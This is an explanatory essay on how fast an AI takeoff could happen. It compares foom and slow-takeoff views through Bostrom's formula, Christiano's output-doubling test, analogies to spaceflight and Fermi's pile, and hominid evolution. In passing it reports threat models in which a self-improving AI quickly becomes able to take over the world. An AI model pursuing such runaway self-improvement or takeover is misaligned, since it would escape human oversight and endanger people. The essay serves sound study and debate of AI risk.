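# Fast and Slow AI Takeoff: How Far Narrow Superhuman Skill Is from Recursive Self-Improvement

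## What takeoff means, and two ways to measure the distance

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as a person to AI far more capable than any person. Researchers disagree about how long it would take, how much the world would change beforehand, and whether it will happen at all. AI systems already beat the best humans at many tasks, but not all. The open question is how far they are from improving AI well enough to cause runaway progress.

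### Good's argument, "foom" and recursive self-improvement

The idea of runaway progress goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, including one better than itself. The better machine could do the same, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

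The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that nobody needs a machine with merely human intelligence, because "it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method". Good answered that if engineers could build such a machine, it was fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He did not explain how he arrived at the factor of two.

Good's conclusion that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow needs the extra assumption that each machine is enough of an improvement to make up for the next design problem being harder. If the problems get harder faster than the designers get better, the improvements continue but get smaller and smaller. The argument also starts with a machine that already beats people at everything, so it does not cover one that is superhuman at mathematics but mediocre at planning a research programme.

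"Foom" comes from an online debate in late 2008 between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). The word is a sound effect for a generally intelligent AI improving its own capabilities very quickly. Hanson opened by summarizing Yudkowsky's view that a machine's intelligence grows faster than a person's, and faster still as it gets smarter, because it can rewrite its code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves by thinking new thoughts. In this summary, a single computer with a large enough advantage might go from below human level to able to take over the world in a few days. Yudkowsky put it differently, writing that once an AI feeds much of its output back into its own ability to produce ideas, the curve is "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

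Foom is driven by recursive self-improvement, which *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms and compares to reinvesting the returns on a bond. An investor with $100 in bonds at 10% receives $10 every year if they spend the interest, but $10, then $11, then $12.10 if they buy more bonds with it. Yudkowsky expected such a loop either to peter out or to go foom, and thought a gentle takeoff would have to pass through a small "keyhole" between the two. One reader objected that his equation permits any rate of growth, so it can't distinguish a slow takeoff from a fast one until somebody estimates the rate.

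Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), counts AI that creates or selects better training data for the next generation of models, and says this is plausibly happening already. In this wide sense, recursive self-improvement is any AI work that yields better AI, which then does the work better, with or without humans in the loop. An intelligence explosion also requires this loop to be powerful enough that progress keeps accelerating instead of fading.

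### Fast and slow

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. According to Katja Grace (2014) in *Superintelligence 6*, a summary for a reading group on the book, he considers a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Other writers use different boundaries. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, describes a "soft" takeoff as one lasting years or decades, so a three-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition but soft by LessWrong's.

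In 2018, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by world output, the total value of what the world economy produces in a year, rather than by intelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by Scott Alexander, quotes his prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. If events follow that order, takeoff is slow. The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins, because any four years that contain a one-year doubling also contain a doubling. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, growing just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano expects a slow takeoff because a powerful technology usually follows a cruder version that is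 already useful.

The two measures can give different answers. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could advance gradually and still add little to the economy until it is about to become transformative, so a takeoff that is slow in technology would be fast in output. A comment on the same essay works through the arithmetic, assuming that AI substitutes perfectly for human work, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling starts when AI output equals human output, because the total then goes from 2 units to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 of human output. Over those four years the total rises from about 1.01 to 2, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes a four-year doubling before the one-year doubling starts, so the takeoff just qualifies as slow.

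If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of the economy starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output. In the four years before that, AI adds only about 12% to the economy. This counts as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI output grows smoothly in both cases. Regulation can also push the test toward a fast result. Yudkowsky argues that governments may keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology works, in which case capable AI would exist without showing up in output.

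A slow takeoff may still leave little time. Under Christiano's test, the one-year doubling may begin as soon as the four-year doubling ends, so an economy could go from familiar growth to doubling in a single year within about five years. Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, compares the two camps by supposing that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. On the fast view, AI improves its own software to far beyond human level within months, then takes months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI must first automate the physical side of its own production as well, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra also describes a third group, who expect no takeoff and think automated science will speed up research modestly or merely keep it going at its old pace.

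A slow takeoff is not necessarily a late one. For a given date of AGI (AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks), a slow takeoff brings large effects *earlier*, because weaker AI will have transformed the world by then. Yudkowsky objected to this framing in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their discussion, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large impact to be further in the future. Cotra concedes that anyone who expects a slower takeoff probably also expects it to start later.

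Speed is also separate from continuity, which is whether progress stays on its earlier trend or jumps away from it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a minor journal, but the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. People living through that year would call the change sudden, even though the trend never broke. A jump could also be followed by slow progress, for example if one invention put AI ten years ahead of its trend.

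Concentration, meaning how far one project pulls ahead of everyone else, is a third matter. Hanson wrote that a leader's margin widens when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and narrows when rivals can learn from leaks or share technical standards. He noted that farming and industry gave early adopters much less dominance than some older innovations had, mainly, he thought, because information leaked more easily. The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine its concentration, since ten companies could go through a six-month takeoff side by side, or one government could monopolize a twenty-year one. Foom combines a short takeoff, a single project and self-improvement, so evidence for one of these is not in itself evidence for the other two.

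### The stages in between

Five stages are useful for locating the disagreement.

1. Narrow superhuman skill: AI outperforms the best humans at some tasks and not at others.
2. AI that assists research: people choose the questions and judge the results, and AI does part of the work.
3. AI that does all AI research: the human researchers could leave and progress would not slow down.
4. A loop that sustains itself: each round of improvement speeds up the next by enough to keep progress accelerating.
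5. Superintelligence: AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

AI has reached the first two. The feats that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They also write that the automation of AI research has only just begun.

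A tool can help its makers improve it and still create only a very weak feedback loop. Suppose, to use Grace's example, that Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. A tool has to take over a large share of its makers' work before the feedback becomes noticeable.

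Bostrom calls the point where it does "crossover", beyond which a system's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions". Crossover can come before full automation, for instance when AI does 60% of the useful work and people do the rest. Full automation does not guarantee a self-sustaining loop. If each advance is much harder to find than the last, a fully automated laboratory will slow down, just as one staffed by people would.

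Forecasters also define the two ends of the scale differently, so they can agree on every event of the next ten years and still report different takeoff lengths. AGI belongs somewhere around the third stage, but Cotra observes that the people who expect it within a year or two disproportionately have a mild version in mind, which makes the remaining distance to superintelligence longer. Genewein and colleagues place the far end higher than the list above does, describing superintelligence as more capable than large organizations of humans.

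### Effort and capability

When people call the last leap "large", they may mean either the *effort gap* or the *capability gap*. The effort gap between two stages is the research, computing power and time needed to get from one to the other. The capability gap is how much more AI can do at the later stage.

Critics of fast takeoff usually measure the distance in effort. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls it "simply absurd" that AI research could go from clearly below human level to clearly above it in hours or days, because scientific and engineering projects do not finish that quickly. It also calls it implausible that one key insight would be enough, since AI research has progressed slowly and steadily over sixty years. Proponents usually measure the distance in capability. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky takes the difference between humans and chimpanzees as weak evidence that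 general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes "far more powerful once the last gear is added".

These positions are compatible, because the last missing part might take thirty years to build and still greatly increase what the system can do. In his remark about doubling the cost, Good paired a small effort gap with an enormous capability gap. A sceptic could argue the opposite, that the final stage will be very expensive and add little capability.

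A formula of Bostrom's helps to keep the two apart:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and machines put into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. If recalcitrance stays constant, the total effort is the capability gap multiplied by recalcitrance, and the time is that effort divided by optimization power.

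As an example with invented numbers, suppose we measure capability in points and effort in researcher-years, and start with 1,000 researchers. If the next stage is 10 points away and each point takes 5,000 researcher-years, the team gains a fifth of a point a year and needs 50 years. The capability gap is small, but the effort gap is large. With a large capability gap of 100 points and a small effort gap, at only 10 researcher-years per point, the team needs one year. The table adds a case in which both gaps are large, and shows what happens if AI raises the workforce to the equivalent of 100,000 researchers.

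| Case | Capability gap (points) | Cost per point (researcher-years) | Total effort (researcher-years) | Time with 1,000 researchers | Time with 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large effort gap | 10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 50 years | 6 months |
| Large capability gap | 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 year | about 4 days |
| Both large | 100 | 5,000 | 500,000 | 500 years | 5 years |

In the bottom row, the takeoff is over in five years even if a critic is right that the last stage needs 500 years of work at the present rate. To argue for a slower takeoff, the critic would have to dispute the last column, which depends on whether AI labour replaces researchers a hundred to one or whether slow experiments and scarce computing power hold it back.

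A weakness of the formula is that nobody knows what a point of intelligence is. A participant in the reading group asked whether a computer that calculates twice as many square roots per second is twice as smart, or only smarter by some fixed amount because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead. The same problem affects recalcitrance, because the effort needed per point can rise or fall over the same research history depending on the scale.

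Bostrom used the formula to argue that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. He expected optimization power to rise, first because human-level AI would attract money and talent, and after crossover because the AI would do much of the work itself. He thought recalcitrance might well fall at the same time, for example because a project could buy far more hardware, or because an AI could quickly read and learn from the whole internet.

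Grace was not persuaded. She considers the approach to crossover the most controversial step, because Bostrom has to assume either that crossover is already close when AI reaches human level or that the effort before crossover is enough to produce explosive growth. Others in the discussion doubted the easy gains. One commenter argued that developers would probably have used up the spare hardware and reading material on the way to human level. Language models have in fact read much of the internet while still falling short of people in many ways. Another commenter complained that the chapter gives no figure for how much optimization power would grow or how much of it crossover requires.

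## Analogies: spaceflight, chain reactions and the scale of minds

Nobody can yet put numbers into Bostrom's formula, so much of the argument about the gap relies on analogies. Sceptics of a fast takeoff tend to choose spaceflight, where the next destination can be far more distant than the last. People who expect a fast takeoff often prefer chain reactions, where adding a little uranium to a pile can make the reaction self-sustaining. These analogies can't measure the gap in AI, but they help identify which facts about AI would make it large or small.

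### Mars and Alpha Centauri

Suppose narrow superhuman AI is like interplanetary travel, and explosive self-improvement is like interstellar travel. Probes have visited every planet in the solar system, but none has reached another star. Mars comes within about 55 million km of Earth. Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, is about 41 trillion km away, or 750,000 times as far. If the gap in AI is similarly large, today's many superhuman feats are weak evidence that explosive self-improvement is near.

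Fuel is an even bigger obstacle than distance. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 44 years to reach Alpha Centauri. The rocket equation gives the fuel it needs to get up to that speed:

mass ratio = e^(change in speed / exhaust speed)

The mass ratio is the rocket's mass with full tanks divided by its mass with empty ones. The best chemical engines expel their exhaust at about 4.5 km/s. Leaving Earth orbit for Mars takes a change in speed of about 3.6 km/s, so the mass ratio is e^0.8, or about 2.2, and a little over half of the rocket has to be fuel. Reaching a tenth of light speed, or 30,000 km/s, would take a mass ratio of e^6,667, a number with about 2,900 digits. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so there isn't enough matter in it to fuel the trip.

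Comparing AI to interstellar spaceflight implies both that the next stage is far away and that the present method can't get there however much we scale it up. One of these claims can be true without the other. Alpha Centauri is equally far away for every engine, but the mass ratio a rocket needs to get there depends enormously on its exhaust speed. The table shows what would happen if engineers could keep doubling that speed.

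| Doublings of exhaust speed | Exhaust speed (km/s) | Mass ratio for a tenth of light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | e^6,667 |
| 4 | 72 | about 10^181 |
| 8 | 1,152 | about 200 billion |
| 9 | 2,304 | about 450,000 |
| 10 | 4,608 | about 670 |
| 11 | 9,216 | about 26 |

The trip stays infeasible for the first eight doublings of exhaust speed, and three more bring it within reach of a very large engineering project. Someone who judged progress by whether a ship could make the trip would see none for most of that time. Even the first doubling needs a different kind of engine, because the energy in chemical bonds limits how fast a chemical engine's exhaust can go. A goal can therefore be far beyond the old method and still go from infeasible to feasible quickly at the end, provided that people keep finding better engines.

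Distance is a poor guide to effort inside the solar system too. Reaching low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, takes a speed change of about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. Travelling the tens of millions of kilometres from there to Mars takes only 3.6 km/s more. A rocket in orbit has therefore covered less than a hundred-thousandth of the distance to Mars but made more than 70% of the required speed change.

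Getting partway makes the rest easier on some journeys but not others. Centauri Dreams' *Is Interstellar Flight Inevitable?* (2023) observes that people imagine a spacefaring future by extending the history of exploration, with Captain Cook as their model. Cook's ship could stay away for years because it took on supplies along the way, but a starship would have almost nowhere to do that. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), however, describes a probe that would land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward. The first landing would be the hard part, since later landings would follow from it. Armstrong and Sandberg worked through the physics of such probes and argued that within decades humanity could launch a project to colonize the whole reachable universe.

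The main weakness of the interstellar comparison is that recursive self-improvement is more like the copying probe than like a bigger fuel tank. The other weakness is that the figure of 750,000 comes from astronomy, and nobody has measured a corresponding quantity in AI.

### Aeroplanes, trees and gunpowder

Several writers have used analogies to make the second claim, that the present method has a ceiling. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, compares AI to heavier-than-air flight. He likens AI research from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to an engine light enough for an aeroplane. He expects this technology to change the world as much as aeroplanes did. But in his analogy human-level intelligence is the Moon, which aeroplanes can't reach however much engineers improve them. Getting there takes rockets, which use "a different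 set of principles, equations, and methodologies". His barrier comes earlier than the one in the interstellar comparison, because he doubts that present methods will reach even human level.

Brooks adds that nobody knows how deep the gravity well is. For planets of the same density, surface gravity grows in proportion to diameter, and so does the speed a rocket needs for a low orbit. Ignoring air resistance and other losses, a chemical rocket needs a mass ratio of about 6 to orbit the Earth, about 33 to orbit a planet twice as wide, and about 1,100 to orbit one four times as wide. Brooks thinks chemical rockets would probably fail on the planet twice as wide and might never work on the one four times as wide. He writes that two hundred years ago, nobody could have argued convincingly that chemical rockets could or couldn't reach the Moon.

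Given this ignorance, the well should be as likely to be shallow as deep, yet Brooks is sure that human-level intelligence will stay out of reach for "a long, long time". He acknowledges that he held this belief before he found the analogy, so the analogy illustrates his view but doesn't independently support it. He also doesn't name a task that an "aeroplane" could never do, so it's hard to say whether it counts against him that deep learning systems have since gone from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous theorems.

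The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the mistake Brooks has in mind the first-step fallacy, which is to assume that an early success lies on a continuous path to the goal. He compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the Moon. The monkey is a little closer to the Moon, but trees are only so tall, and climbing them is no preparation for building a rocket. Dreyfus first made his case against programs that followed hand-written rules, and those did stall. Researchers eventually got much further with neural networks, but the change of method took decades.

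In *there is no hard takeoff*, the programmer George Hotz (geohot, 2023) makes a similar argument about scale. By the end of 2017, a single algorithm had mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, and AI seemed to him "one FOOM away" from becoming superhuman at the universe. He answers that the universe has many orders of magnitude more states than Go. But the number of states is a bad measure of difficulty. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the program mastered it after seeing a tiny fraction of them.

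Gunpowder is a better example because its limits could be calculated in advance. Its exhaust speed is roughly 1 km/s, so a gunpowder rocket would need a mass ratio of about 12,000 to reach orbit, compared with about 8 for the best liquid fuels. Epoch AI recounts that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903, 41 years before any rocket reached outer space, that liquid fuels would be good enough for space travel and gunpowder would not. Epoch AI concedes that it picked this example because the forecast succeeded. AI has no counterpart to Tsiolkovsky's equation, so someone who says that language models have a similar limit may be right but can't support the claim with a calculation.

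The obvious reply to all these comparisons is that an AI system that is good at research, unlike gunpowder, ladders or aeroplanes, could help to find the method that replaces it. A ceiling on the present method therefore matters only if it is too low for the system to do useful research. If language models stall just above that level, the ceiling may hardly slow progress, but if they stall just below it, people will have to find the next method mostly on their own, as they did after the rule-based programs stalled.

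A reader of Brooks's essay raised a related objection, that there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, but there are many useful things to build between today's AI and human-level AI. The reader thought these could encourage researchers either to build longer ladders or to build parts of the eventual rocket that are useful on their own. The reader preferred a comparison with chemistry, where people once thought that making organic molecules required a vital force, and chemists then made more and more complex ones.

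Someone can believe that language models will hit a ceiling and still expect a fast takeoff. *Foom &amp; Doom 1* predicts that a "far more powerful and compute-efficient kind of AI" will emerge suddenly, from a different approach than today's language models, into a world that is not ready for it. On that view, the ceiling on language models makes the takeoff more abrupt, because the new method arrives without a long run of weaker products. It is hard to predict when that will happen. Neuroscientists have long looked for the brain's learning method without finding it, and a failure of language models would not in itself bring that discovery closer.

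Progress can also stop for reasons unrelated to the method. *A Medium Scenario* (Lenthall-Cleary, Gaboriault and Lopez, 2025), an imagined account of the next few years, opens with the last Apollo astronauts leaving the Moon in December 1972. In the story, nobody ever walks on another world again, though it was natural to expect travel to the stars after humanity had gone from no spaceflight to walking on the Moon in little more than a decade.

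Apollo ended for lack of money and purpose. Each step in rocketry had also needed a much larger effort than the one before. *The Curve of Capability* traces the field from Robert Goddard's first crude liquid-fuel rockets to a project with half a million people working on it. A Moon landing earned nothing that could pay for a landing on Mars, whereas AI companies can sell each model and also use it to build the next one. The Apollo comparison would fit AI much better if each new model cost more than the previous one could earn.

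### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky thinks people misjudge the distance because they have the wrong scale in mind. In Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model*, he writes that intelligence in everyday life seems to run from the "village idiot" at the bottom to Einstein at the top. He draws a different scale, on which a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, the last two almost touching, and the line continues a long way to the right. The village idiot and Einstein both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he supposes that they differ only by some minor "engine tweaks". If he is right, an AI that reaches the level of an ordinary person has almost no further to go to pass the best scientist, and will move through the human range very quickly.

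He also argues that minds could be far more capable than Einstein's. Human brains evolved for hunting and arguing over food, and they need full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If an important insight takes five minutes, a mind that did nothing else for sixteen hours a day would have 5,760 of them a month. This is an argument about how large the capability gap could be, not about how much effort it would take to build such a mind.

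The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". They may have been measuring different things. Yudkowsky was counting differences in brain design, while someone who counts achievements will put Einstein a long way from most people. Takeoff depends on the distance an AI developer has to cover, and a small difference in design can still be very hard to find. The anatomical argument, which relies on shared brain parts, would also put a mouse right next to Einstein, because a mouse has a hippocampus and a cerebellum too, and nobody thinks the step between them is a minor tweak.

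Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues imagine a future in which Hofstadter's instinct is correct and the spread of human intelligence proves "far wider than most people suspected". Building an AI that matches a clever person is then much harder than building one that matches a typical person. By spring 2027 in their story, the best models can do most office jobs, but about 4% of people are still smarter than the models, and AI research is hard to automate because it needs those people. They offer the story as an illustration and don't claim to predict the details. If the human range is that wide, AI could transform the economy and then take years to move through the top few percent of human ability.

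AI crossed the human range quickly in mathematics, the clearest test so far. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 an AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI went from below a schoolchild's level to beyond the best mathematicians in about three years, much as Yudkowsky's scale would suggest.

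It is still only one ability. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that they solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. His follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), points out that GPT-6 can solve such problems but can't edit his videos. A system that is far past Einstein in one respect and behind an ordinary employee in another has no single place on Yudkowsky's line. The speed of the crossing is also ambiguous evidence that the distance is short, because companies rapidly increased the money and computing power they put into these models during the same three years.

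### Fermi's pile

People on the other side of the argument also use the Moon as an analogy. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the Moon and two days to go the rest of the way. Brooks considers how high one kind of vehicle can climb, while MIRI considers the whole history of the species that kept inventing new vehicles. Both descriptions fit the same journey, and which one fits AI depends, again, on whether AI helps invent its successor.

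MIRI's main analogy is a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. Physicists write *k* for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1. Adding a little more uranium can raise *k* smoothly past 1, and no single neutron behaves differently when this happens. MIRI calls this a threshold effect and thinks that intelligence probably has at least one, mainly because of the comparison between humans and chimpanzees that Yudkowsky made earlier in *Hard Takeoff*.

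On December 2, 1942, in Chicago, a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi took the first pile of uranium and graphite past *k* = 1, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from If Anyone Builds It, Fermi raised *k* to 1.0006 and stopped. Another 0.65% would have brought the pile to the point where a reaction explodes.

Timing makes the difference. Most neutrons come out at once, but a fraction of a percent emerge seconds later. While *k* is only just above 1, the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so the average generation lasts roughly a tenth of a second. At a *k* of 1.0006, the reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double, or about two minutes, which gives an operator plenty of time to push a control rod back in. If all the neutrons came out at once, a generation in a graphite pile would last about a thousandth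 of a second, and the reaction would double roughly every second at the same *k*. Once *k* exceeds 1 by more than 0.65%, the reaction can grow without waiting for the delayed neutrons.

Fermi could bring the pile to criticality safely because he could measure how close it was. The team laid about two layers per shift and took a neutron reading at the end of each shift. *Chicago Pile 1* describes how Fermi used the readings to calculate a figure that fell toward one as the pile approached criticality, and how the builders could leave out twenty layers. The University of Chicago Magazine reports that he was confident in his calculations. The team still had ten hand-operated control rods, any one of which would stop the reaction, two more that would drop in automatically, and a last one hanging from a rope that somebody could cut.

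AI developers have no such countdown. A commenter on *recursion magic* asked whether there is a critical mass of intelligence for foom and whether anyone could work out how much is needed. MIRI says nobody knows. It might take a model three or four times larger, the same ratio as between human and chimpanzee brains, or a new architecture and a decade of research. The missing capability might be long-term memory or the ability to keep learning after training.

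MIRI's own figures are evidence against the simplest of these possibilities. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. Models therefore quadrupled in size about five times in four years. They improved a great deal, but no takeoff followed. A threshold may still lie ahead, since the early models started from such a low level, but making a model three or four times larger is not enough by itself to cause a takeoff.

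The pile also differs from AI in that it could not grow by itself, even after it went critical. The chain reaction multiplied neutrons but added no uranium, and people stacked every layer. An AI that improves AI would be changing its own *k*. That could make it more explosive than uranium if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, or less explosive if the system uses up the easy discoveries first and *k* falls back below 1.

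### A quiet crossing

Even if AI research has a critical point, it may pass that point long before anything dramatic happens. Suppose each trip round the loop takes a year, because developers have to run experiments, train a new model and put it to work. With a *k* of 1.1, the loop's output would double about every seven years. This growth would be self-sustaining, but it would look like that of an ordinary successful industry. On this view, the moment of crossing is unimportant, and people should watch how quickly the pace is rising.

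Other technologies already have loops of this sort. The philosopher Magnus Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, points out that computers have long made calculations no human could make, and that engineers in nearly every field rely on them to design new tools. Superhuman abilities therefore already help to produce further superhuman abilities, and the result has been steady growth, "hardly an abrupt intelligence explosion". *The Curve of Capability* offers a reason why growth has been steady in the case of chips. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, but each design needs twice as much computing power as the last to be finished in the same time, so the gains from the loop are used up by the harder design work.

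But a chip-design program, like the search engine in Grace's example, speeds up only part of its makers' work, so these cases are weaker evidence about what happens when AI does nearly all of that work.

A quiet crossing doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff either. Christiano has long expected AI to transform the world gradually at first, but he now thinks things could move very quickly. In a podcast interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that self-improvement doesn't begin at one fixed moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest, with people increasingly out of the loop and each advance bringing the next one sooner.

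### Does getting partway help?

The analogies disagree most about whether early progress makes later progress easier. Climbing a taller tree doesn't help anyone reach the Moon, while a probe that copies itself makes every later star easier to reach. For AI, the question is whether a system that is superhuman at some things and still poor at others makes the remaining improvements easier to find.

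Patel expects narrow skill at AI research to raise AI's general ability. In Patel's view, AI research has the features that let AI advance so fast in mathematics. Researchers can check many ideas by measurement, for instance by testing how well a model predicts text it has never seen. A system that is very good at this narrow work would produce better learning methods, which tend to be useful everywhere. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, and it also worked for images. Patel expects as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

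Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replied that somebody has to define the measure before an AI can improve on it. In her view, turning vague aims into targets that a system can't cheat on is most of the work of building AGI. If she is right, an AI that is superhuman at hitting targets could, like a faster aeroplane, leave the slow part of the job untouched.

To help settle this, researchers could let AI systems look for better training methods using only a few measurable targets, then test the resulting models on unrelated work, such as running a project for a month. If the models also improve at that work, getting partway helps, but if the gains stay close to the targets, Wu's objection stands.

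That would still leave the strength of the loop unknown. To estimate it, researchers would have to measure how much faster a team makes the next advance with the newest model than with the previous one, and how much harder that advance is than the last. The difficulty is hard to compare because nobody can rerun an old discovery with the field as it was. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, calculates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, but says that the field needs better data.

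The last unknown is how long each trip round the feedback loop takes, which made the difference between Fermi's two-minute doubling and an explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this generation time and describes it as neglected. In AI, the slow steps include training a large model and building the data centres for it, which slow the loop much as the late neutrons slowed the pile. If AI systems found a way to make large improvements without those steps, for example by changing a model that is already running, the pace could jump even if each round of improvement was no bigger than before.

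## Evidence from evolution and the brain

Analogies can't tell us how strong a self-improvement loop would be, but evolution has left a record of one process that turned animal minds into minds that can build nuclear reactors. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that this record points to a fast takeoff, because a modest change to the brain over a short evolutionary period brought an enormous gain in ability. His critics mostly accept the facts about apes and humans but disagree about what caused the gain.

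### From apes to people

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the growth took about five million years. Yudkowsky divides that time into 3.2 million years from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. The second stretch took a little over half as long as the first. It should have taken far longer if every improvement to the brain had been much harder to find than the last.

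This comparison depends on how much the brain improved in each period, and there is no good measure of that. Yudkowsky relies on brain size, tools, campfires and the shape of the throat, which he thinks changed at a steady or slightly rising rate.

He infers more from the growth of brains. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. If extra thinking were worth little, individuals with smaller brains would do better, because they could use the spare energy elsewhere, for example in their immune systems. Brains grew instead, so better designs must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Similarly, economists know that more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light in total.

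But the growth in brain size also stopped. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so Yudkowsky concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains recently. He considers it plausible that the benefits of larger brains have levelled off, either because extra thinking stopped leading to more children or because extra tissue stopped producing much more thinking. Only the second explanation would count against a fast takeoff, and fossils can't show which is right.

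A critic could also say that the last stretch was short only because selection for intelligence had become much more intense. Yudkowsky replies with a result from population genetics. If a mutation raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations to do so, while one with a 0.03% advantage has a 0.06% chance and takes 87,500 generations. At 20 years each, that is 1.75 million years, or nearly all the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. Mutations that improved the brain must therefore have kept bringing sizeable advantages, or very little evolution would have happened.

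However, these advantages are measured in offspring, and a slightly more intelligent person can have many more offspring if people compete mainly with one another. Yudkowsky acknowledges this for competition over mates, where being only slightly cleverer than a rival may be enough to win the mate. An AI trying to improve its own design does not get this extra benefit from outdoing rivals.

Yudkowsky argues that natural selection improved brains from the outside under fairly steady pressure, and that intelligence rose at least in proportion to the cumulative pressure. An AI that redesigns itself would instead supply the pressure, which would increase as the AI got smarter. As in *Hard Takeoff*, he expects such a system either to stall or to improve at a runaway pace. But even if returns stay proportional and growth is exponential, the doubling time could be a week or thirty years.

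Yudkowsky then argues that what was easy for evolution should be no harder for engineers, who can imagine a whole design before building it. Evolution can't plan ahead, and it has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel because the intermediate forms rarely arise. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach human level. Complex animals appeared roughly 550 million years ago, and the step from *Homo erectus* to humans took only the last 1.8 million years. If engineering took time in the same proportion, which he doesn't claim, that step would take about three months.

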